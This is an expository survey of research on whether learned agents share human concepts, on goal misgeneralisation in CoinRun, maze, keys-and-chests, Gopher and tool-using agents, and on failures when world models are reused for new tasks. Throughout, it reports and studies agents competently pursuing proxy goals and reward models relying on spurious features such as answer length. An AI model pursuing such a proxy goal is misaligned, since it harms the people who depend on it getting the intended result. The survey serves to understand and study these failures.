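AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. It plans with the exact rules of chess instead of a learned predictor, so it is not a world-model agent in that sense, but it did learn how to evaluate positions and which moves to consider. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could find many human chess concepts in its network. Because AlphaZero had never seen a human game, shared human data cannot explain this convergence.

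AlphaZero also had concepts that the best players lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines it had considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's internal code such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the codes along the preferred and the inferior line. They kept v as sparse as possible and treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

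The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because codes from human games could describe them just as well as codes from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without receiving names or descriptions of the concepts.

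| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%, where "correct" meant matching AlphaZero's choice. Of the 13 concepts tested, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then moved it to the same central square. That pawn move weakened the black king's shelter just enough for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. One player described a move from the same concept as useful but "not natural".

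The low initial scores are good evidence that some of AlphaZero's concepts were unfamiliar even to world champions, and the gains suggest that people can learn some of them from a few examples. The evidence for learning is weaker because there was no control group, the players may just have learned to look for odd moves, and the first filter had already selected concepts that were easy to teach to another network. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the 97.6% is not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding. Schut and colleagues also found it hard to say what the examples of a concept had in common. This matters to a designer who wants to put the concept in a goal and needs to know what it covers, though a grandmaster can use it without a definition.

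Even familiar concepts can be hard to find in some parts of a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Their best probes identified concepts such as control of the centre with about 80 to 85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65% by layer 15 of 18. The network may have used these concepts in early layers and discarded them in later ones, where it selects a move. When the researchers trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on games with shuffled starting positions, the best method's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points on each of the six concepts, though some of that loss may come from the probes rather than the network.

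### From having a concept to aiming at it

Even if convergence holds for cups and water levels, and the kitchen robot's code contains "the cup is full", the designers still have to make the goal refer to that concept. If abstractions are discrete, as Wentworth claims, this is easier, because a rough indication is enough when there are no near-identical alternatives. But a very different concept, such as the sound of the pouring, can fit the same training examples. The goal may also need restating if the robot's ontology changes as it learns.

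Concepts such as harm and consent are less likely to converge. Two patients can sign the same form in the same way when one understood the risks and the other was afraid to refuse. A recording of the signing would be the same in both cases, so consent is not redundant in the way that temperature is, and people who know all the facts may still disagree about the second patient. A reader of Wentworth's post similarly argued that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but the concept of justice also depends on human social instincts, which came from one particular evolutionary history. Another reader gave an example from American law, which once held that landowners controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height. Aircraft made that rule impractical, so the law changed. Data about land could not have shown where to set the new limit, because that depended on what people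 wanted from the concept of ownership.

The reader who raised justice also pointed out that a concept can become natural once influential enough agents use it, because it then helps predict what happens elsewhere. Wentworth agreed. A model that has to predict what hospitals and courts do would benefit from a concept close to consent, and training on human writing should encourage it to learn one. This is some reason for optimism about models trained on text, but less about a world model trained only on images and actions. Even a text-trained model might learn what a court will call consent instead of consent itself, and the two differ whenever the court is mistaken.

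Strong optimisation causes errors even with ordinary concepts. The errors in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem are averages over the situations that the agents expect. If a learned concept of fullness disagrees with the human one in one situation in a thousand, this adds at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, far less than the 0.12 bits in the coin example. But a planner chooses the future that scores best, which may be one where the two concepts disagree. Suppose that one in every thousand futures the robot imagines has foam at the rim, that its code counts this as full, and that foam always scores best because it rises faster than water. If the robot compares ten independently sampled futures, it has about a 1% chance of finding one with foam and choosing it. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 futures and to over 99.9% with 10,000. The learned concept is equally accurate in all three cases,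 and the robot chooses foam more often only because it compares more futures.

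## How an agent comes to pursue a proxy goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Suppose the kitchen robot's designers reward it only for full cups, and every training cup gives off the same rising note as the water nears the rim. Producing that note is a proxy goal, because it calls for nearly the same behaviour as filling the cup in training, but not elsewhere. A robot that pursues the note fills the training cups correctly, but it overfills a paper cup that muffles the sound, because it keeps pouring to produce the note.

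### Wrong goals, wrong rewards and incompetence

Designers can cause similar behaviour by rewarding the wrong thing, for instance by fitting a microphone and rewarding the robot for the note. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two cases by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. If making the note over a half-empty cup scores highly, the designers rewarded the wrong thing, but if it scores poorly, the reward was correct and the robot learned the wrong goal.

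*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a single agent to show how pursuing a proxy goal differs from incompetence. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, in a simulated 3D world full of obstacles. During training, a partner bot often led the way in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a case of incompetence. When they swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent still steered round the obstacles and followed the bot. It kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included its own past rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's skill lowered its score.

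Competence is hard to define. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, that it was heading for some goal or that it was following a fixed rule linking what lay directly in front of it to its next move. They tested this on hand-built paths in a grid world. A path to the goal's former location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route had about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Shah and colleagues instead require that a little extra tuning would get the agent to do the intended task. This excludes agents that do something else because the intended task has become too hard for them.

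An agent can also have the right goal but the wrong concept. In Atari Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height closely tracks the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that rely on the opponent's paddle and do worse when the opponent stands still after returning the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) shows such an agent moving down and missing the ball when the opponent is invisible. These agents have no explicit world model. They presumably still aim to return the ball, but they use a poor substitute for its position.

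### Why a correct reward can leave the goal open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal version of the problem. Let U be the training reward and Ũ some other goal. A distribution σ fixes how likely each situation is, and S is the set of distributions available in training. An agent is a rule that supplies a policy for every distribution. Write Opt(U, σ) for the set of policies that earn the most U under σ. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if

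Opt(U, σ) = Opt(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S

and Ũ diverges substantially from U if there is some distribution σ̃ where every policy in Opt(Ũ, σ̃) does very badly on U. An agent misgeneralises if it is optimal for U throughout S but, on new distributions, is optimal for Ũ and does very badly on U.

Their Lemma 1 covers any training method that could return any agent optimal on S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a method may return an agent that misgeneralises.

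In the kitchen, U rewards full cups, Ũ rewards the note, and S contains only cups that ring. Some agent is optimal for the note under every distribution, including those with paper cups, because an agent can be any assignment of policies to distributions. On each training distribution, this agent's policy is optimal for the note and therefore, by ambiguity, for full cups. The training method may therefore return this agent.

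Divergence also implies that there is a distribution σ̃ where an agent pursuing the note does very badly at filling cups. This distribution must be a new one outside S, because within S every policy that is optimal for the note is also optimal for full cups. In such a distribution, for example a kitchen with paper cups, the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

The proof is short because the premise is already close to the conclusion. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either. The lemma doesn't give the probability that the method returns the wrong agent, and it doesn't cover a method that reliably favours the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its designers describe the world with the same variables, so a robot can share all of its designers' concepts and still learn to pursue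 the note.

A single silent cup in training would remove the exact ambiguity, but the robot could still learn to seek the note because real training only approximates the optimum. If one training cup in a thousand is silent and the note-seeking robot fails on every silent cup, it loses only 0.1% of the available reward, and training may never correct the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that this failure remains possible when training approximately maximises average reward.

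### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally, using agents that had no explicit world model and mapped images directly to actions. An actor network chose the moves, and a critic network estimated future reward. The agents usually trained on 100,000 generated levels, so they could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and dodges monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only moved or jumped to the right at random. The small difference may just reflect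 the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah and colleagues, who used a different training algorithm, found that their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

The agent could have been aiming for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. This suggests the actor had learned to move right, but the critic had learned a different proxy during the same training. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

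In the maze experiment, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the experimenters then put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the corner. It relied on location even when the training mazes had varied the cheese's position within a small region near the corner.

In another experiment, the agent trained in mazes where the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the line blocked the way. Langosco and colleagues point out that this is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines. The training reward is consistent with pursuing either yellow objects or lines, and some designers might not have known which they meant.

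In the keys and chests environment, every chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was useful, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Langosco and colleagues report much lower reward in the test mazes than in training, but they don't report how often the agent behaved this way. This failure is milder than the one in CoinRun because much of the harm is delay.

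Shah and colleagues found a case without navigation in the language model Gopher. They showed it ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6". In every example, the expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" and answered only after the user replied "6", even though the instructions at the top of the prompt told it to give the answer once it had all the values. The examples were all in the prompt, so the case involved no reward or further training.

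For each intended goal, the table lists the human concept in it, the most plausible substitute, and which of the four conditions for having the concept failed.

| Experiment | Human concept | Learned substitute | Failed condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin | Moving right | The goal refers to the concept |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese | The upper right corner | The goal refers to the concept |
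| Keys and chests | An opened chest | A collected key | The goal refers to the concept |
| Gopher | A value still unknown | Asking at least once | The goal refers to the concept, or the concept holds in new situations |

Behaviour alone is not enough to fully confirm the entries in the last column. The CoinRun agent may have registered the displaced coin and ignored it, or it may have represented coins only when they were next to the end wall. In the second case, the concept failed in new situations. Gopher is harder to classify because the number of questions it asked usually matched the number of unknowns, which suggests that it had the concept and that the concept failed only when there were no unknowns. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking inside the network.

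The pattern has since appeared in language-model agents that use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), the factual questions used in training came with a particular pair of tags and usually needed a web search, while maths questions needed a Python interpreter. When the experimenters added the tags to a maths question, the agent searched the web. This agent has no explicit world model either.

### What decides between goals that fit equally well

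According to Shah and colleagues, which of several equally good solutions a network learns depends on inductive bias (the kinds of solution that the network and its training algorithm tend to produce) and on chance, such as the random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to detect or gives more frequent feedback. Collecting keys has both advantages over opening chests, because each chest requires a key.

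A small calculation shows why ease of detection matters. Suppose the robot estimates reward from two readings:

r̂ = w₁ · level + w₂ · sound

In training, a full cup gives a level of 1 and a sound of 3, and any other cup gives 0 for both. The correct reward is 1 for a full cup and 0 otherwise, so any weights w₁ on the level and w₂ on the sound with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 predict it perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its reading. Starting from zero, it ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The estimate then relies mostly on the sound, only because that reading is three times as large. A silent full cup gets an estimate of 0.1, while the sound without a full cup gets 0.9.

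Even when the training data distinguish the goals, it matters how often they do. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents without world models gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught them. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no points. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering useless shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Likewise, moving the coin in even a small share of CoinRun's training levels makes the failure much less common.

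When neither goal has an obvious advantage in the data, the network's own bias can determine which one the agent learns. This probably explains the maze agent's preference for yellow over lines. The difference between CoinRun's actor and critic is harder to explain, because the two shared most of their image-processing network. It may come from what each was trained to do. The actor could do well by moving right in almost every frame, whereas the critic had to estimate how soon the reward would arrive, and the end wall was a good indicator of that. An agent previously trained on other tasks may also have biases from that training.

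These explanations all came after the experiments, and no one can yet use them to predict reliably which goal a new agent will learn. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

### When the goal is a separate reward model

A literature search found no demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in a Dreamer-type or planning agent, though researchers have come close to testing for it. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on CoinRun and on the games that Langosco and colleagues adapted for their maze and keys-and-chests experiments. DreamerV3 scored 9.86 on CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10. But the coin is at the right-hand end of ordinary levels, so an agent whose only goal was to go right could score just as well. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World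 Models* (2021) studied generalisation in MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model and learned reward and value estimates. Success on new levels can identify an agent's goal only if some of those levels separate the goal from its proxies.

Known failures of world-model agents are often failures of prediction. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of DreamerV3 and four other agents. In rollouts, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason. A new policy trained only inside DreamerV3's frozen model scored −20.9 in the real game, where the minimum is −21, while the original agent scored −5.5. The low score isn't evidence of a wrong goal, because a policy trained in a world where the ball disappears will play badly whatever its goal. The result comes from one training run per agent.

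A separate reward model changes where a wrong goal can arise. In TD-MPC2, designers can examine the reward and value estimates on chosen latent states, or replace them while keeping the dynamics model. DreamerV3's actor could still learn to pursue a proxy goal, as the CoinRun actor did, even if the reward estimate were correct. LeWorldModel learns no reward, so if a goal photograph also makes the arm's position part of the goal, the error is closer to a wrong reward than to goal misgeneralisation.

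A reward model that takes latent states as input can't use information the encoder has left out. The encoder also affects how prominent each quantity is in the latent state. In the calculation above, the sound had more influence because its reading was larger. In a world-model agent, the size of such readings depends partly on the loss used to train the encoder, so a loss that favours conspicuous or predictable quantities can make a proxy easier for the reward model to learn.

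Research on language models has found reward models that rely on the wrong features. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for a reward model that learns to depend on a spurious correlation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives the example of answer length, which can raise the predicted reward without affecting the true one. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes how a latent representation can treat easily extracted information about the type of prompt as a cause of reward, when prompt type is correlated in training with the label that specifies which objective to score by. These reward models are not part of agents that plan with a world model, but the same problem could arise in such agents.

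Giving the reward model human concepts does not solve this, because it can still combine them into the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It scores a flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. But in both training examples she chose the only non-stop flight, which happened to leave at night. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, which fit her choices equally well. Offered two non-stop flights, one costing 4 units by day and one costing 8 at night, the user would score them −4 and −11. The assistant scores them 4 and 10 and books the more expensive night flight.

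Better prediction can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned transition model and a separate, systematically biased reward model. Improving the transition model would probably reduce incompetent behaviour, but it could increase goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would plan more effectively towards the wrong goal. Suppose the kitchen robot's reward model tracks the rising note. While its transition model is crude, the robot can find no way to produce the note except filling a cup. Once the transition model improves, the robot might find that running the tap into a narrow bottle produces the note sooner, and leave the cup empty.

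## What a world model loses when it is reused for a new task

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned to fill cups and its designers now want it to put them away. Gathering new experience is slow and breaks dishes, so they want to keep the world model and change only the goal. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, list this transfer of knowledge between tasks as a main attraction of world-model agents. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, point out that people generally want one robot to handle many objects, and that training a separate representation for each is impractical.

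A reused model can fail because its encoder discarded a distinction that only the new task needs. It can also fail because its dynamics model learned the habits of whoever produced the training data, and so predicts what that demonstrator would have done instead of what the robot's action would cause. Neither problem necessarily shows up on the old task.

### Distinctions the old task did not need

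A state abstraction is a rule for treating several states as one. Bisimulation is a strict version, which groups two states only if they have the same reward and the same future. Formally, whenever s and s′ are in the same group,

R(s, a) = R(s′, a) and P(G | s, a) = P(G | s′, a)

for every action a and every group G, where R is the reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state falls in group G. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to work by Dean and colleagues in 1997 and explains the name: systems related in this way can simulate each other.

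Keeping every state separate trivially satisfies the condition, but the coarsest bisimulation is more useful because it merges as many states as the condition allows. An agent that receives only a state's group no longer has to model the wallpaper and can still perform optimally, though this is guaranteed only for the task that R came from.

In a hypothetical example, a cup stands on the left or right of a counter and is red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot points left or right, and then the episode ends. In task one, the robot gets a reward of 1 for pointing at the cup. In task two, it gets a reward of 1 for pointing at the shelf where the cup belongs, which is on the left for red cups and on the right for blue ones.

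| Cup | Task one pays for pointing | Group | Task two pays for pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, red | Left | A | Left |
| Left, blue | Left | A | Right |
| Right, red | Right | B | Left |
| Right, blue | Right | B | Right |

Under task one, the two cups on the left earn the same reward for each action, and so do the two on the right. There are no later states to tell them apart, so the coarsest bisimulation has two groups, A and B, and these are enough for a perfect score. For task two, let the robot point left with probability p in group A and with probability q in group B. Its chance of success is

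¼ [p + (1 − p) + q + (1 − q)] = ½

Both p and q cancel, so no policy that uses this code beats chance. A better planner or longer policy training would not help, because the code has no information about colour. The robot could do better only by getting that information from elsewhere, for instance if it could try the same cup again after its first answer earned no reward.

Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with two doors. A bisimulation learned from rewards for opening door A keeps the state of door A and discards that of door B, so it cannot be used to open door B. Such a code is guaranteed to work for a new reward only if every variable the new reward depends on also affected the old one, directly or through later states. For example, if blue cups were more slippery and the first task penalised dropping cups, the code would have kept the colour.

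### Indecision or a confident mistake

When the colour is missing, the robot's behaviour depends on how the designers specify the new task. Suppose they freeze the encoder and train a new reward model on task two, with all four kinds of cup equally common. The reward model can do no better than predict 0.5 for either action. The robot then has no reason to prefer either shelf, and the designers can tell that something is missing because the training error stops falling while still large.

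The outcome is worse if colour and position are correlated in the new training data. If 95% of the cups on the left are red and 95% of those on the right are blue, the reward model predicts 0.95 for pointing left in group A, and the robot is right 95% of the time. When someone later puts a blue cup on the left, the robot points at the red shelf just as confidently. This is goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, moving the coin in some training levels helped because training could still change what the network extracted from the image. Here the code is frozen and omits colour, so extra examples of blue cups on the left only move the estimate from 0.95 towards 0.5, making the robot less confident but still unable to tell red cups from blue ones.

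A goal photograph can lead the planner to a confident mistake even without any correlation. If the encoder gives red and blue cups the same code, a photograph of the gripper holding a red cup has the same vector g as an outcome where it holds a blue one. The squared distance ‖ẑ − g‖² is then zero, so the planner scores fetching the wrong cup as complete success.

### How much a trained encoder discards

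Freed and colleagues trained VIBES, a variant of Dreamer that has no decoder. Its loss favours a latent state that predicts the reward and the next latent state as well as the full history would. They proved that if some encoder and model can do this exactly, and the data cover all histories and actions, then the best encoders group histories into a bisimulation. However, an encoder that discards nothing is also consistent with this result. The limited capacity of the latent state is what pushes VIBES to merge histories, so how much it discards has to be measured by experiment.

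In one test, a simulated robot arm lifted a cube in front of photographs of 88 indoor scenes. For each video frame, Freed and colleagues found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar codes. With DreamerV3, 41% of these neighbours had the same background as the original, compared with 8% with VIBES. If the codes held no information about the background, the figure would be about 1%. VIBES had therefore lost most of the information about the background, but a later task that depended on it might still be able to use what remained.

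VIBES also seems to have merged situations that people would readily distinguish. In a task where a jointed arm must touch a target, it gave similar codes to scenes that differed by a rotation of the arm and the target together. The same joint movements solve both scenes, so the agent doesn't need to separate them for this task. An agent later instructed to point the arm at the window would need the absolute direction. This evidence comes from the neighbours of 20 sampled codes, and Freed and colleagues did not train a second task on the merged code, but they state that the representation has to be relearned when the reward changes.

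Scarce rewards make the problem worse. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that methods based on bisimulation may struggle when rewards are sparse or absent. If the data contain no rewards at all, every state has the same reward and the same future by this definition, so the coarsest bisimulation puts all states in one group.

### Dynamics that predict the demonstrator

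A model can keep every distinction and still learn the wrong thing about actions. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, show how this can happen when the training data are recordings of a skilled demonstrator. Let T(z, a) be the true next state, and suppose the demonstrator always takes the action π(z) in state z. Now consider the predictor

T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z))

This predictor ignores the action it is given. On every recorded step the action was π(z), so every prediction is correct and the training error is zero. It fails only when given a different action, as happens when a planner compares alternatives. If the demonstrator always closed the tap as the water reached the rim, the predictor predicts a full cup and a dry counter even for the action "leave the tap open", so the planner gives closing the tap and leaving it open the same score. The argument is weaker when demonstrators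 vary their actions, but wherever the data pair a state with only a few actions, training barely constrains the predictions for the other actions.

A model can also ignore the action in part. Let z be the distance between a robot and a block, and let the action a add to that distance, so the true rule is z′ = z + a. Suppose the demonstrator halves the distance at every step, which means a = −z/2. Every predictor of the form

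z′ = (½ + c/2) z + c a

then fits the recordings perfectly, whatever the value of c. With c = 1 it is the true rule, and with c = 0 it ignores the action. Now let the robot stand at distance 4 and consider moving 2 away from the block. The true result is 6, but the predictor with c = 0 gives 2 and the one with c = ½ gives 4, as if the robot had not moved.

Nam and colleagues looked for reduced sensitivity of this kind in LeWorldModel. They held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine alternatives and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less where the demonstrations were most uniform, such as when an agent was approaching a block it was about to push. Actions matter less in some places, for instance against a wall, so low sensitivity isn't always an error. A model that had absorbed the behaviour in its demonstrations would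 show this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the predictions were wrong.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

To test the consequences, Nam and colleagues built eight new tasks from four existing ones. In the existing tasks, an agent moves through a gap between two rooms (TwoRoom), pushes a T-shaped block to a target (Push-T), uses an arm to put a peg into a slot (Insert-Peg), or uses a gripper to move a cube (Cube). The new tasks keep the same physics but change the goal. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block.

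Every position, angle and action in the new tasks, taken separately, had to be typical of the original recordings. At least 95% of the new values had to lie in regions that were not unusually sparse in those recordings, and further checks covered their range and distance from the average. All eight tasks passed, so a model that had learned what actions do should cope with them, because only the combinations are new. A separate measurement estimated how much of each new task the recordings already covered, based on complete combinations of state and action.

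All the agents planned by searching over rollouts from their world models, and they trained only on demonstrations of the original tasks. Two of them, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, were introduced earlier. The Sensorimotor World Model resembles LeWorldModel but uses inverse dynamics in place of SIGReg, and DriftWorld generates future images directly. The last column gives results for a predictor with LeWorldModel's architecture that received the true positions and angles from the simulator instead of images. Each goal was a state that a recorded episode reached 25 steps after the start, and the table gives the percentage of goals reached within 50 steps.

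| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| TR-Route (follow a bent path) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Push-T | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 93 |
| Avoid-T (go to a corner) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T (place the block upside down) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 71 |
| Anti-goal (push the block away) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 81 |
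| Insert-Peg | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 74 |
| Avoid-Peg (move round the box) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg (pull the peg out) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 17 |
| Cube | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop (move without the cube) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal (grip opposite edges) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 19 |

A fifth image-based model, IRASim, reached only 5% of the goals on Push-T itself and none on Avoid-T.

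Avoid-T is easier than Push-T for anything that can predict movement, yet three of the four image-based models in the table did far worse on it. Behaviour absorbed from the demonstrations cannot fully explain this, because three different predictors trained on the same demonstrations, but given the true state, all reached at least 99% on Avoid-T. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information about how actions move the agent, and the problem arose in the step from images to codes. Familiar positions of the agent and the block can combine into an image unlike any in training, which an encoder may encode incorrectly. If a planner ranks futures by the distance between codes, its performance also depends on how much the agent's position contributes to that distance.

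Average prediction error was a poor predictor of these failures. LeWorldModel's error was 42% higher on Avoid-T than on Push-T, but DriftWorld's was 29% lower, even though its success rate fell from 43% to zero. The error is measured on recorded actions, whereas the planner also uses predictions for actions that were not recorded.

When the new task involved contact with an object, even the predictors with the true state got worse. The predictor in the table fell from 93% on Push-T to 71% on Stack-T, and from 74% on Insert-Peg to 17% on Extract-Peg. Its prediction error was 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, but both errors were small (about 0.002 and 0.000005). Nam and colleagues suggest that an action in free space has much the same effect everywhere, so a model can learn the effect in one place and reuse it in another. During contact, the effect depends on how the agent, the object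 and the action combine, and the recordings don't include the new combinations.

Nam and colleagues used the new tasks only for testing, so we don't know how well this planner would do with a model trained on Extract-Peg. Some of the decline may have occurred only because pulling out a peg is harder than the original task. The Cube results are especially hard to interpret because the predictor with the true state reached only 30% of the goals on the original task.

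### New colours, shapes and backgrounds

Reuse usually brings new objects and rooms as well as new goals. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested how well planning on Push-T withstands such changes. It compared LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM, which learns its own image code as LeWorldModel does but uses a loss with more terms.

When the starts and goals came from expert demonstrations, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, DINO-WM 92% and PLDM 78%. When they came from an agent acting at random, the success rates fell to 51%, 20% and 51%, even though the scene looked the same. The experimenters then changed one property at a time.

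| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 51 | 20 |
| Colour of the agent | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Shape of the agent | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Most of these figures are multiples of two, which suggests that each comes from about 50 episodes. Small differences may therefore be chance, but the large drops are clear. LeWorldModel and PLDM lost most of their success when the background changed colour, although that colour has nothing to do with pushing a block. DINO-WM lost less, but its success rate was lower to begin with.

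The results for colour complicate the earlier evidence that LeWorldModel's code contains little information about colour. Recolouring a block affects planning, which should not happen if the code ignores colour. A code may therefore be unsuitable for finding the red cup and still change enough with colour to spoil a plan that doesn't depend on colour.

A finer test varied the background across the colour wheel. LeWorldModel planned well on backgrounds close to the original white and on green ones, which match the target's colour, but its success rate fell sharply on strong red, blue or purple. Maes and colleagues take this to mean that the model depends on particular colour contrasts instead of the task's geometry. They also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans, using 256 episodes for each kind of data. The two sets of errors largely overlapped, even when the data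 were very different from the training data, so a low prediction error did not guarantee a successful plan.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for absorbed behaviour is to record more varied behaviour, since a predictor that ignores the action fails once the same state appears with several actions. Covering every combination of state and action is much harder. In Push-T, the state and action together are described by seven numbers, so dividing each into ten ranges gives ten million combinations. Cube has 18 numbers, which gives a billion billion. Nam and colleagues add that developers often can't tell which combinations are reachable, and that those working from a fixed set of recordings may have no way to fill a gap they have found. Filling the gaps on a real robot also means deliberately recording behaviour such as leaving the tap open.

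Inverse dynamics needs no additional data. The Sensorimotor World Model did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T, but it did worse than LeWorldModel on Stack-T and fell from 70% on Insert-Peg to 24% on Extract-Peg. The derivation above suggests that the method is limited when the demonstrator always takes the action π(z), because a network can then infer the action from the first state alone, without any information about what the action changed.

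Factored dynamics reduce the number of combinations that the data must cover. The water level at the next moment depends on the present level, the tap and the width of the cup, but not on the colour of the wall or the posture of the arm. A model that predicts each variable from three inputs needs about a thousand combinations per variable at the same resolution, however many variables the world has. Nam and colleagues prove that if the model has learned each of these small rules to within an error ε_k, and every input to every rule stays within the range seen in training, the error of the whole prediction is at most

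√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

even for combinations of the whole state and action that never occurred in training. The rules may differ between free movement, contact and grasping, and the model must recognise which applies. Nam and colleagues present this as an illustration of what would suffice, since nothing guarantees that training on demonstrations finds the right rules. Nor would factoring help the robot whose demonstrator always closed the tap at the rim. A full cup under an open tap is a new input to the rule for the water level itself.

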